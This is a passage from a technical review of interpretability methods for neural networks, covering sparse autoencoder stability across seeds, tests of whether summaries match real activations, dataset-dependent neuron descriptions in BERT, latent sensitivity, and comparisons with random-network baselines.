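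The formula allows atoms that are far from every real activation, like the middle of the ring, because each atom is an average of centroids, which are already averages. Fel and colleagues prove that if the averaged points are perpendicular, an atom's OOD score is at most 1 minus its largest weight. An atom with a weight of 0.9 on one point therefore scores at most 0.1. But an atom that averages 100 perpendicular points equally has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with each, so it can score 0.9.

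If the mean has been subtracted from the activations, the origin lies inside the hull, and so does a short enough vector in any direction along which the activations vary. The hull therefore doesn't restrict which of these directions atoms can point in. The low score of 0.060 describes the atoms that training produced, and the hull doesn't guarantee it.

### Two runs that began in the same place

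Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found a simpler explanation for the high stability. Every archetypal run uses the same centroids, and W starts with a weight of 1 on a different centroid for each atom. Two runs therefore begin with identical dictionaries, although their initial encoder weights and data order differ. The TopK runs in the comparison started from different random atoms.

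Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where runs agree at the end of training, from stabilization, where runs that start with different dictionaries converge during training. Only stabilization suggests that the data determine the dictionary. To test for it, they trained pairs of autoencoders on activations from a middle layer of Pythia-160M, using 50 million tokens. Throughout training, they measured the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) from each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other run.

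With the shared start, the distance between archetypal runs stayed at about zero. When W and Λ started from different random values, that distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. The distance between ordinary TopK runs with random starts fell to 0.17, so the archetypal constraint made independent runs converge more slowly.

They then used the centroids as the starting atoms of an ordinary TopK autoencoder. The distances below come from one-to-one matching, so a lower distance means a more stable dictionary.

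| Method and start | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 R² | Pythia distance | Pythia R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, centroid start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, centroid start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The shared start made the ordinary autoencoder more stable than the archetypal one, and the ordinary one also reconstructed the activations better. Brzozowski and Chung report a fourth condition, an archetypal autoencoder with its constraint switched off. Its results match the last row exactly because it performs the same calculation, so they aren't additional evidence.

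The archetypal runs on Pythia ended 0.170 apart here, but the distance between them stayed at about zero in the experiment that tracked them during training. The two experiments used different text, training lengths and distance measures, any of which could explain the difference. In both experiments, something other than the constraint made the runs agree.

### A mean that nobody subtracted

The second criticism concerns the kind of shared offset that made the happy and sad texts look alike by cosine similarity. Suppose that each atom is the sum of a shared mean μ and an individual part of length r, and that all of these parts are perpendicular to one another and to μ. Any two atoms then have a cosine similarity of

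‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + r²)

Brzozowski and Chung found that the centroids for Pythia had an average cosine similarity of 0.362 with one another, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation. For DINOv2, it fell from 0.298 to about zero. By the formula, a mean only about three quarters as long as the individual parts gives a similarity of 0.362. Two dictionaries that shared only this mean would have a stability of about 0.36 instead of 0.

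The same offset lowers the OOD score. An atom that is an equal average of 100 perpendicular points has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with each, so its OOD score is at most 0.9. If the points instead have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with one another, the atom's similarity with each is 0.55 and its score is at most 0.45, though it still isn't typical of any particular activation.

Fel and colleagues write that they standardized each dimension of the activations, which includes subtracting the mean. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library, so it's unclear how much the offset affected the published scores. The offset can't account for all of the stability. Brzozowski and Chung also subtracted the mean in their own experiments, so their argument about the shared start doesn't depend on the offset.

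Their experiments cover only one class of photographs (rabbits) and one layer of a small language model. They criticize the archetypal method only on stability. Its atoms can still be read as mixtures of typical activations, which may be useful for visualization. They didn't repeat the plausibility and identifiability tests, so those results stand. An ordinary autoencoder that starts from the same centroids would be a fairer comparison for both tests.

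Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that every autoencoder in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. This may explain why other researchers found matching latents between autoencoders trained on different layers.

The positions of matching latents in the dictionary can show whether two runs started from the same weights. If two runs with 16,384 latents start independently, a latent and its match will share a position only about once in 16,384 cases. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports retraining its autoencoders with a different seed and finding that over 99.5% of latents had their best match at the same position. The runs almost certainly started from the same or very similar weights, so their average similarity of 0.93 is weak evidence that independent runs would agree.

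### Good reconstruction from different latents

Reconstruction quality doesn't show whether two dictionaries agree. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared them with versions trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as shared by the same strict rule as Paulo and Belrose. These are their results for BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B:

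| Training activations | Encoder and atom match the same latent | Both similarities also at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

With 5 million activations, almost none of the latents met the strict rule, but the rebuilt activations preserved the model's predictions almost as well as with 500 million. The average difference was 0.007 on a scale where 1 means nothing is lost. Judging by reconstruction alone would therefore make 5 million activations seem nearly enough.

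A match can also be misleading when the similarity is low. In one pair with medium similarity, the latent from the small training set responded to medical words such as "cancer", while its match responded to mathematical expressions and code.

This study varied the amount of data rather than the seed. Two of its three examples of matched pairs occupy the same position in both dictionaries, so the runs probably shared their starting weights. Independent runs might agree even less. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

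### Does an atom need to resemble an activation?

An atom is one component of an activation and needn't resemble the whole, so a high OOD score counts against it only if someone presents it as a typical activation. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", whose activation might be the sum of atoms for tennis, each player, a championship match, England and a decisive victory. None of these atoms needs to point in nearly the same direction as the sum.

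For a component, it's more useful to check whether the activations vary along the atom. In the two-topic reviews, the dot product with the food arrow is 0.5 when the review mentions food and −1 when it doesn't, so the arrow carries information. If the dot product were the same for every input, the atom would describe nothing in the data.

Keeping atoms close to the data can prevent a dictionary from finding the right components. Suppose a child feature occurs only with its parent, their vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, and each has strength 1 whenever it occurs. Any average of activations then contains at least as much of the parent as of the child, so its cosine similarity with the child's vector is at most 0.71. Subtracting the mean removes this limit, because the parent's contribution can then cancel out. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *HiPACE* that atoms confined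 to the hull pick up parts of related features, though they present this as a heuristic that needs an extra assumption.

### Can an unstable atom be real?

An atom can also fail to reappear because runs divide the same region of the space differently. Suppose that part of each activation is spread evenly in every direction within four dimensions. One run might describe this part with four perpendicular atoms a, b, c and d, along with their opposites. Another might use (a + b + c + d)/2, (a + b − c − d)/2, (a − b + c − d)/2 and (a − b − c + d)/2, along with their opposites. Both dictionaries cover the four dimensions equally well, but no atom in one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any atom in the other, so none count as shared.

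Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence in GPT-2 that dictionaries change between runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders from different seeds and looked for each latent of one run in the other 95. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Longer training reduced this unstable share at first, but it was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

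The unstable latents mostly responded to details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often. But the unstable atoms from different runs lay largely in the same lower-dimensional part of the space.

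Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. All 100 features were real parts of the artificial data, so instability doesn't prove that a feature is false. They don't claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way. For those that do, several runs can support a claim about the region they belong to, but the particular latents and their names depend on the seed.

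Another explanation, from Peng and colleagues, is that a dictionary learns the most common features first. Under their assumptions, including a suitable number of active latents, larger dictionaries keep these features and add rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn texts into activations for search and comparison. About 70% of the atoms in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 atoms had matches at every larger size they trained, up to 131,072 atoms. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their atoms, while PCA directions mostly didn't match. If the extra atoms in larger dictionaries describe features too rare for each run to learn reliably, this fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlap less.

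A conclusion about a whole dictionary may also be more stable than the dictionary's individual atoms. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physics equations. Atoms from autoencoders trained with different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, while the paper's measure of how localised the atoms' causal effects are was stable across networks trained with different seeds. The paper therefore didn't test the atoms and the measure against the same source of randomness.

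Atoms that reappear across runs can still be wrong. If the training loss is lower with a combined "red square" atom, independent runs can all learn it. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the atoms that reappeared most often across runs, and these explained nearly as much variance as the originals. This method works well for removing atoms that depend on the seed, but it would keep a "red square" atom that every run learned.

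## Checking a summary against single inputs

Retraining compares a dictionary only with other dictionaries. To find out whether a summary describes anything that happens on a single input, a researcher has to go back to the inputs. That requires a record of which text or image produced each activation, and at which position, because a mean or an atom doesn't contain this information. The procedure then has five steps:

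1. Find the real activations nearest to the summary and read the inputs that produced them.
2. Compare the summary's length with the lengths of real activations from the same layer.
3. Plot all the activations along the direction of interest and mark where the summary falls.
4. Read inputs from the full range of that direction, including some where it is weak or absent.
5. Repeat the exercise on a second dataset.

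Distance and length are useful checks on a mean or centroid that someone presents as a typical activation. A dictionary atom needn't resemble a whole activation, so the useful checks for it are the plot, the full range and the second dataset.

### The nearest real activation

In the earlier example of a misleading mean, half of the activations were (3, 0) and half were (0, 3). Suppose they vary a little, so that each activation has a neighbour about 0.2 away. The mean, (1.5, 1.5), is about 2.12 from the nearest real activation, roughly ten times the usual spacing, so no input produces anything like it. A researcher can measure the spacing by finding the distance from each of several hundred real activations to its nearest neighbour, leaving out neighbours from the same text, which may be unusually close.

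This check can be badly misleading in a large layer. Suppose the activations form one bell-shaped cloud in 1,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. An activation's squared distance from the mean is then the sum of 1,000 numbers that average 1, so the distance is about √1,000, or 31.6. Two activations are about √2,000, or 44.7, apart. The mean is therefore closer to a typical activation than other activations are, and it passes the nearest-distance test although no activation lies near it. Collecting more data barely helps, because even among a million activations, the closest one to the mean is about 28 away, while a typical activation's nearest neighbour is about 40 away.

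*GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) explains this with Pythagoras' theorem. Seen from the centre, two random points lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so the squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. The paper is about scoring image generators, and researchers often judge whether generated images are realistic by their distance from real ones. In one test, the real and generated points lay on spheres that did not intersect, so every score should have been zero, but in high dimensions all the standard scores were above zero.

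The error favours points near the centre. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2023) proves that when real points lie on a sphere in many dimensions, a nearest-neighbour test accepts almost everything inside the sphere and rejects almost everything outside it, unless the number of real points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The proof covers only spheres, but the paper's experiments with two collections of photographs agreed with it. This is a problem for checking averages, because averaging pulls points inwards, where the test accepts almost anything.

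A simple correction is to also count a distance that is too small as a failure. In the cloud, a distance of 28 is far below the usual distance between neighbours. Another correction is to count how many activations have the summary as their nearest neighbour. A real activation is the nearest neighbour of one other activation on average, but the mean of the cloud would be the nearest neighbour of almost all of them, like the single point that erased the groups from a t-SNE plot.

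Some real activations also have high counts. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) describes how a point slightly closer to the mean than the rest can become the nearest neighbour of many others while still far from all of them. The input nearest to a summary may be one of these hubs, and a little noise can change which input is nearest. It is safer to read ten or twenty neighbours than only the nearest one, and to check whether the same inputs also appear near unrelated summaries.

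### Length and density

A length check shows that the mean of the cloud is not a typical activation. The activations' distances from the centre average 31.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the mean of the cloud, at distance 0, is about 45 standard deviations too short. The OOD score for dictionaries doesn't detect this kind of error because it ignores length.

A test that only sets a minimum density will accept the mean of a bell-shaped cloud of activations, because the cloud is densest there. Few activations lie near the mean only because that region has so little volume. In 1,000 dimensions, halving the radius of a ball divides its volume by 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The test should instead require the density at the summary to fall within the range found at real activations. The mean fails this test in 1,000 dimensions, where its density is about e⁵⁰⁰ times too high.

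Researchers should measure lengths from the centre of the activations, because the centre may be far from zero. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the activations of each vocabulary item, then averaged those averages to find an overall centre. In GPT-2's last layer, the centre had a length of 379, and the items' averages were typically about 0.3 times that distance from the centre. A summary at the centre would also have a length of 379, which would look normal because the items' averages have lengths of roughly 396. After subtracting the centre, the summary's length is 0, compared with about 114 for the items' averages.

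A summary's length should also be compared only with the lengths of single activations from the same model and layer. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found that lengths vary little in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but much more in most layers of Gemma, where an odd length is weaker evidence of a problem. A normal length also gives little information about content. Simple classifiers recognised concepts such as sentiment and toxicity about as well after every activation had been rescaled to length 1, but did little better than guessing when given only the length. A steering vector is best compared with the individual differences that it averages, which Braun plots for each dataset.

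A point can pass all of these tests and still match no input. Suppose that each real activation starts with two numbers near (3, 0) or (0, 3), followed by 998 numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A made-up point that starts with (1.5, 1.5) and continues with 998 fresh draws has a length of about 31.7, like the real activations, and is about 44.7 from a typical one, which is also about how far apart real activations are. But a unit that computes ReLU(2 − |x₁ − x₂|) returns 2 on this point and 0 on the real activations. A plot of all the activations along the line between the two groups shows two narrow humps, with the made-up point in the empty space between them. This check requires knowing which line to plot. Good first choices are the difference between two centroids and any direction that the summary is supposed to explain.

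Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that language models also process synthetic activations differently from real ones, even when the two have the same mean and covariance. They passed both kinds through later layers and measured how their lengths changed. Real activations usually grew moderately, while synthetic ones often shrank. At the best layer of each of three models, growth alone ranked a random real activation above a random synthetic one between 96.5% and 99.7% of the time. The synthetic activations behaved more like real ones after further layers, so the difference at one layer may not persist to the output.

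### Inputs from the whole range

People usually name a direction after the inputs that score highest on it, but this can miss other things that activate it. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an image feature for which the generated pictures with the highest activations all contained a tennis ball. Someone who looked only at those pictures would call it a ball detector. At lower activations, the pictures showed green surfaces and painted lines like those of a court, often without a ball.

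A researcher can cover the range of activations by sorting the inputs that activate a latent from weakest to strongest, dividing them into ten equal groups (deciles), and reading several from each. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) turned this into a test. For each question, participants see four texts from one decile of a latent's activations and one text on which the latent is inactive, and they have to pick out the inactive one. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from a small language model and averaged 65%, compared with 78% on the highest deciles. Checking only the top examples would therefore have made the latents seem clearer than they are, though the weaker examples were far from meaningless.

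In another version, all five texts activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile. If the latent only detected whether one thing was present, nobody could tell which text was the odd one. When one text came from the lowest decile and the rest from the highest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. When it had to find a strong example among weak ones, it succeeded about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the latents can't be on-off detectors of a single thing. The latents don't clearly measure the degree of one thing either, because then the two tasks should have been about equally hard.

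### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much the top examples can depend on the dataset. They collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, passages from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces for a special token at the start of the input. They called each number a neuron and looked at the ten sentences that gave it the highest values.

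The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have described the neuron with confidence.

To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or random ones.

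| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Shi and colleagues point out that the study gives no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the rates for neurons and random directions are each uncertain by roughly 15 percentage points, so the two could differ somewhat. But both are far above the rate for random sentences, so finding a pattern in a direction's top ten sentences is almost no evidence that the direction is special.

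Bolukbasi and colleagues separate three causes. One is that each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so the sentence farthest in a given direction is of a different kind in each dataset. A simple linear classifier could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy. This is better evidence than their UMAP plot because the classifier uses the original space.

Another cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The farthest sentences in almost any direction may then be neighbours that resemble one another, even if the direction has no meaning. To test this, the researchers compared the similarities among a direction's top sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically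 significant, but both scores are too low to show that closeness explains most of the patterns.

The last cause is the annotators themselves. Some found about 0.6 patterns per set and one found 1.6.

The illusion persisted after the researchers removed the 10% of Quora questions farthest from the others, so outliers alone don't explain it. They too had seemed a likely explanation, because the farthest 1% filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, and one question about a rap lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons.

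A different top ten in a second dataset is evidence against a description only if the activation values are comparable. If neuron 221 really did detect questions about songs, novels would contain few of them, and the rest of the top ten would be inputs that activate the neuron less. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the datasets in pairs, the ranges of the top ten values overlapped only 38% of the time, so many of the conflicting patterns may come from quite different levels of activation. A fairer test would be to pool the datasets and read inputs with similar values from each.

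The researchers also looked beyond the top sentences by checking whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from the lowest fifth of a neuron's values to the highest. Within a single dataset, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It was true in all four datasets for only 1.9%. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so BERT does have some directions with a consistent meaning. But fewer than one in ten of the relationships found in any single dataset held in all of them.

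Latents may have a similar problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) investigates why classifiers built from latents did badly on data unlike their training data. It reports that removing latents a language model judged irrelevant helped on two datasets, then considers whether the latents themselves generalize poorly to new data.

### How often a latent misses

A latent may fire on inputs that don't fit its description, or stay inactive on inputs that do. Both errors are easy to count in artificial data, where the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) matches each latent to the most similar true feature and measures its precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) and its recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present). Reading the inputs that activate a latent can reveal poor precision but not poor recall, such as that caused by absorption.

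In a real network, researchers estimate sensitivity, which is close to recall. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activate a latent and asked it to write ten more like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. This method doesn't use a written description of the latent, so a bad description can't lower the score.

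One study tested a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents. Of the 1,347 latents that seemed easiest to interpret, with auto-interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning that they missed at least half of the new texts that should have activated them. Of these, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. To check that the new texts were suitable, human judges compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with its real examples, without knowing which kind of text they were judging. They rated 79% as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for texts that did activate the latent.

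Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Absorption, which also increases with dictionary size, would produce this trend. The averages may be too high, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out latents that fired very rarely or needed a long context to fire. These made up 79% of their sample from the largest dictionary.

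Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases instead of new texts in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and checked whether latents active on a text were still active on a paraphrase of it. Among rare latents, which they define as those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations, average sensitivity fell from 0.650 in a dictionary of 3,072 latents with K = 32 to 0.585 in one of 12,288 latents with K = 128. When they varied the two settings separately, dictionary size hardly mattered, but raising K from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497, while reconstruction improved.

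They trace the loss to the cutoff between the K highest-scoring latents and the rest. With a larger K, more latents are only just above the cutoff, and a slight change of wording can push them out. Of the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. A latent's margin over the cutoff is therefore worth recording when someone relies on that latent being active. Penalizing such reversals during training raised sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555 on a separate set of texts, but didn't help in Gemma-2-9B.

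The two studies disagree about how sensitivity changes with the number of active latents. Tian and colleagues found that it rises with L0, while Huang and colleagues found that it falls as K grows. A likely reason is that Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of a text before checking which latents were active. Their autoencoders had learned from single tokens, and a latent that fires strongly on one word may be inactive when the activations are averaged. Their results therefore describe how latents respond to averaged activations, which GPT-2 never computes. Rarity doesn't explain the disagreement, because Tian and colleagues included latents that fired as few as 15 times in 2 million tokens, far rarer than 0.5%.

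Sensitivity also fell for latents outside the group they call rare. For latents that fire on 5% to 50% of activations, it fell by about the same amount, from 0.683 to 0.617. About three quarters of the working latents in the larger dictionary were too rare to be included in any of these averages.

Even one extra word can change which latents are active. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel" in a fixed sentence. Adding one to five adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun, even though the latents for "shovel" should stay active for a yellow shovel. Absorption is probably not the main cause, because autoencoders designed to reduce it showed similar losses. But some of the losses may be correct, since a latent that responds to a noun directly after "a" should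 switch off when an adjective comes between them.

Low recall may also indicate that a latent depends on the random seed. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined 98 latents in a protein model that each respond to one type of residue, a building block of proteins. Latents with higher recall, meaning they fired on a larger share of their residue type, tended to reappear more reliably in other training runs (rank correlation 0.58). Only 4 of the 33 latents with the lowest recall had matches in other runs with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

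## Comparing the result with random baselines

Reading the inputs behind a summary shows whether a description fits them, but not how much of the fit comes from the network, because text and photographs already have structure before a network processes them. Researchers can test this by repeating the whole analysis without the factor they think explains the result, such as the network's training. If a dictionary learned from a network with random weights is as easy to interpret as one learned from the trained network, ease of interpretation is not evidence that a latent reflects anything the network learned.

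### Saliency maps and edge detectors

This kind of check became well known through research on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's answer. The simplest maps show the gradient, which is how fast the classifier's score changes with each pixel. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using a classifier. Some of the maps looked very similar to that output. An outline of a bird can therefore seem to explain how a network recognised the bird even if the outline doesn't depend on the network.

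Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for saliency maps. In one, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new maps with the original. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that explains how a network recognises birds should change a lot in both tests.

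Maps made from plain gradients changed when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while it computes the gradient, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. A third group of methods multiplies the gradient by the image. With several layers randomised, their maps still looked like the bird, because the multiplication copies the image's shape into the map. But their correlation with the original map fell to about zero when the comparison included the sign of each value. Whether these methods passed therefore depended on how similarity was measured, and looking at the maps was a poor way to judge it.

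A method can also fail because the task is too easy. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a handwritten digit on a blank background leaves only one thing to highlight, so a correct map of the trained network and a map of a random one may look alike. They designed tasks where the right answer is less obvious. In one, each input contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. Plain gradients passed too, which led Yona and Greenfeld to doubt that such tests can be used to determine which of two methods is better.

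### What each baseline removes

Researchers who study activations can choose from several baselines. In the table, "embedding" means the vector that represents a token before a language model's first layer.

| Baseline | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Everything the network learned | The architecture and the patterns in the text |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the layers learned | What the network learned about each token by itself |
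| A new random vector each time a token occurs | The link between a token and its starting vector | The trained layers |
| Random atoms or a random encoder | Part of what the dictionary learned | The trained network and the rest of the dictionary |
| Shuffled labels | The link between inputs and labels | The inputs and the number with each label |

A comparison with a random baseline shows only whether the result depends on what the baseline removes. For example, random unembedding vectors reproduced the polytopes of animal words, which undermined the claim that the shapes came from training.

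### Sparse autoencoders trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used the first three baselines on Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first had the model's weights from before training. The second replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings and unembedding vectors. As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so a word started from a different vector every time it appeared.

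They trained TopK autoencoders on activations from these models, usually on 100 million tokens with 32 latents active at a time, and sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each latent. It then read new passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens activate the latent. The auto-interpretability score was the chance that Llama ranked a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would give 0.5.

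In the smallest models, the random versions had lower auto-interpretability scores than the trained version, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the trained and random versions.

A random network could score this well because it can still represent a word consistently. Suppose the word "serendipity" always starts as the same random list of numbers. Random layers will change the list, but the result may still be similar each time the word appears. An autoencoder can then devote a latent to it, and the description "the word serendipity" will predict that latent almost perfectly. When the noise control removes this consistency, the scores fall sharply.

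Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how closely each latent was tied to particular tokens. They took the texts that activate a latent most, worked out the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each token t, and computed the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Measured in bits, a latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, entropy was usually lower, and latents did not become more complex in later layers.

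A latent can have high entropy without being abstract. The noise control had high entropy in every layer, because a latent that fires on unrelated words spreads its activity over many tokens. A latent is a better candidate for something the network computes if it fires on many different tokens and a short description still predicts where it fires. Heap and colleagues present the entropy measure only as a proof of concept, and they don't claim that autoencoders learn no more from trained models than from random ones.

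They suggest two reasons why random networks give such interpretable latents. The first is that text is already sparse, since any passage involves only a few of all possible concepts, and random layers preserve this. If an activation is x = Dz, where z has few nonzero codes, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The codes stay the same and only the atoms change, from D to WD. The second reason is that random networks may make their inputs look sparser than they were. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, autoencoders could rebuild the outputs with sparser codes than they needed for the inputs. The same happened with Gaussian noise, so part of the apparent sparsity can come from the architecture. Heap and colleagues leave open which of the two reasons explains the results for language models.

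### Chess boards and a one-layer model

Two earlier studies found clear differences between trained and random networks. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained autoencoders on two small language models that had learned chess or Othello from lists of moves. The lists don't show the board, so a model has to infer the position of the pieces. Researchers can then look for known properties of the board, such as a knight on f3.

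The coverage score is the average, across properties, of the best F1 score any single latent achieves. Board reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find latents that indicate a property with at least 95% precision, then tries to rebuild the positions in another 1,000 games from those latents.

| Method and network | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
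|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random networks' coverage is above zero, but a latent can score above zero without carrying any information about the board. If a property is present in a fraction p of positions, a latent that fires on every position has an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p) for that property, which is 0.26 when p is 0.15.

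Heap and colleagues suggest that board games give a different result because useful concepts in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, are not necessarily rare the way concepts in language are. I think the scores explain more of the difference.

A knight's position depends on many earlier moves, so a random network has little chance of computing it. Auto-interpretability scores are also high for latents that respond to single tokens, and a random network provides those without any training.

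Probes can predict some facts about a chess game even from a network that has no understanding of the board. Shi and colleagues note that in the same study, probes on a random network reached 0.89 for castling rights (whether a player may still make a special move with the king and a rook), which correlate with the move number and the notation. In the trained network's first layer, where probes find little information about the board, reconstruction still reached 0.52 when it included pieces on their starting squares. A score of 0.9 would therefore be strong evidence that a network represents the board if the probe were locating a knight in the middle of the board, but not if it were predicting castling rights.

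In the other study, *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of a single-layer language model and trained a dictionary on the resulting activations. Many of its latents fired on single tokens, such as "span" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical text, and the researchers found no sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training had given the original model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would produce. This fits the lower scores that Heap and colleagues found for small random models.

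But a latent for a single token is not necessarily an artifact. Small dictionaries for the trained model also had latents that fired on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. In larger dictionaries, these split into latents for the same token in different contexts, which had different effects on the model's predictions.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomized part of the dictionary instead. They already had reason to doubt the usual measures, because on their artificial data all four dictionary designs explained most of the variance but missed most of the known directions. TopK missed the fewest.

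This can happen because the directions in that test differed widely in frequency. The most common was active in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000, with the rest spread evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. The most common 9% of directions therefore account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the rarest half for less than 1%, so an autoencoder that misses the rarest half loses almost no explained variance.

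For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random atoms that never change, while the encoder learns as usual.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random atoms, but each can move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.
- The frozen encoder has random directions for reading the activations, while the thresholds and the atoms learn.

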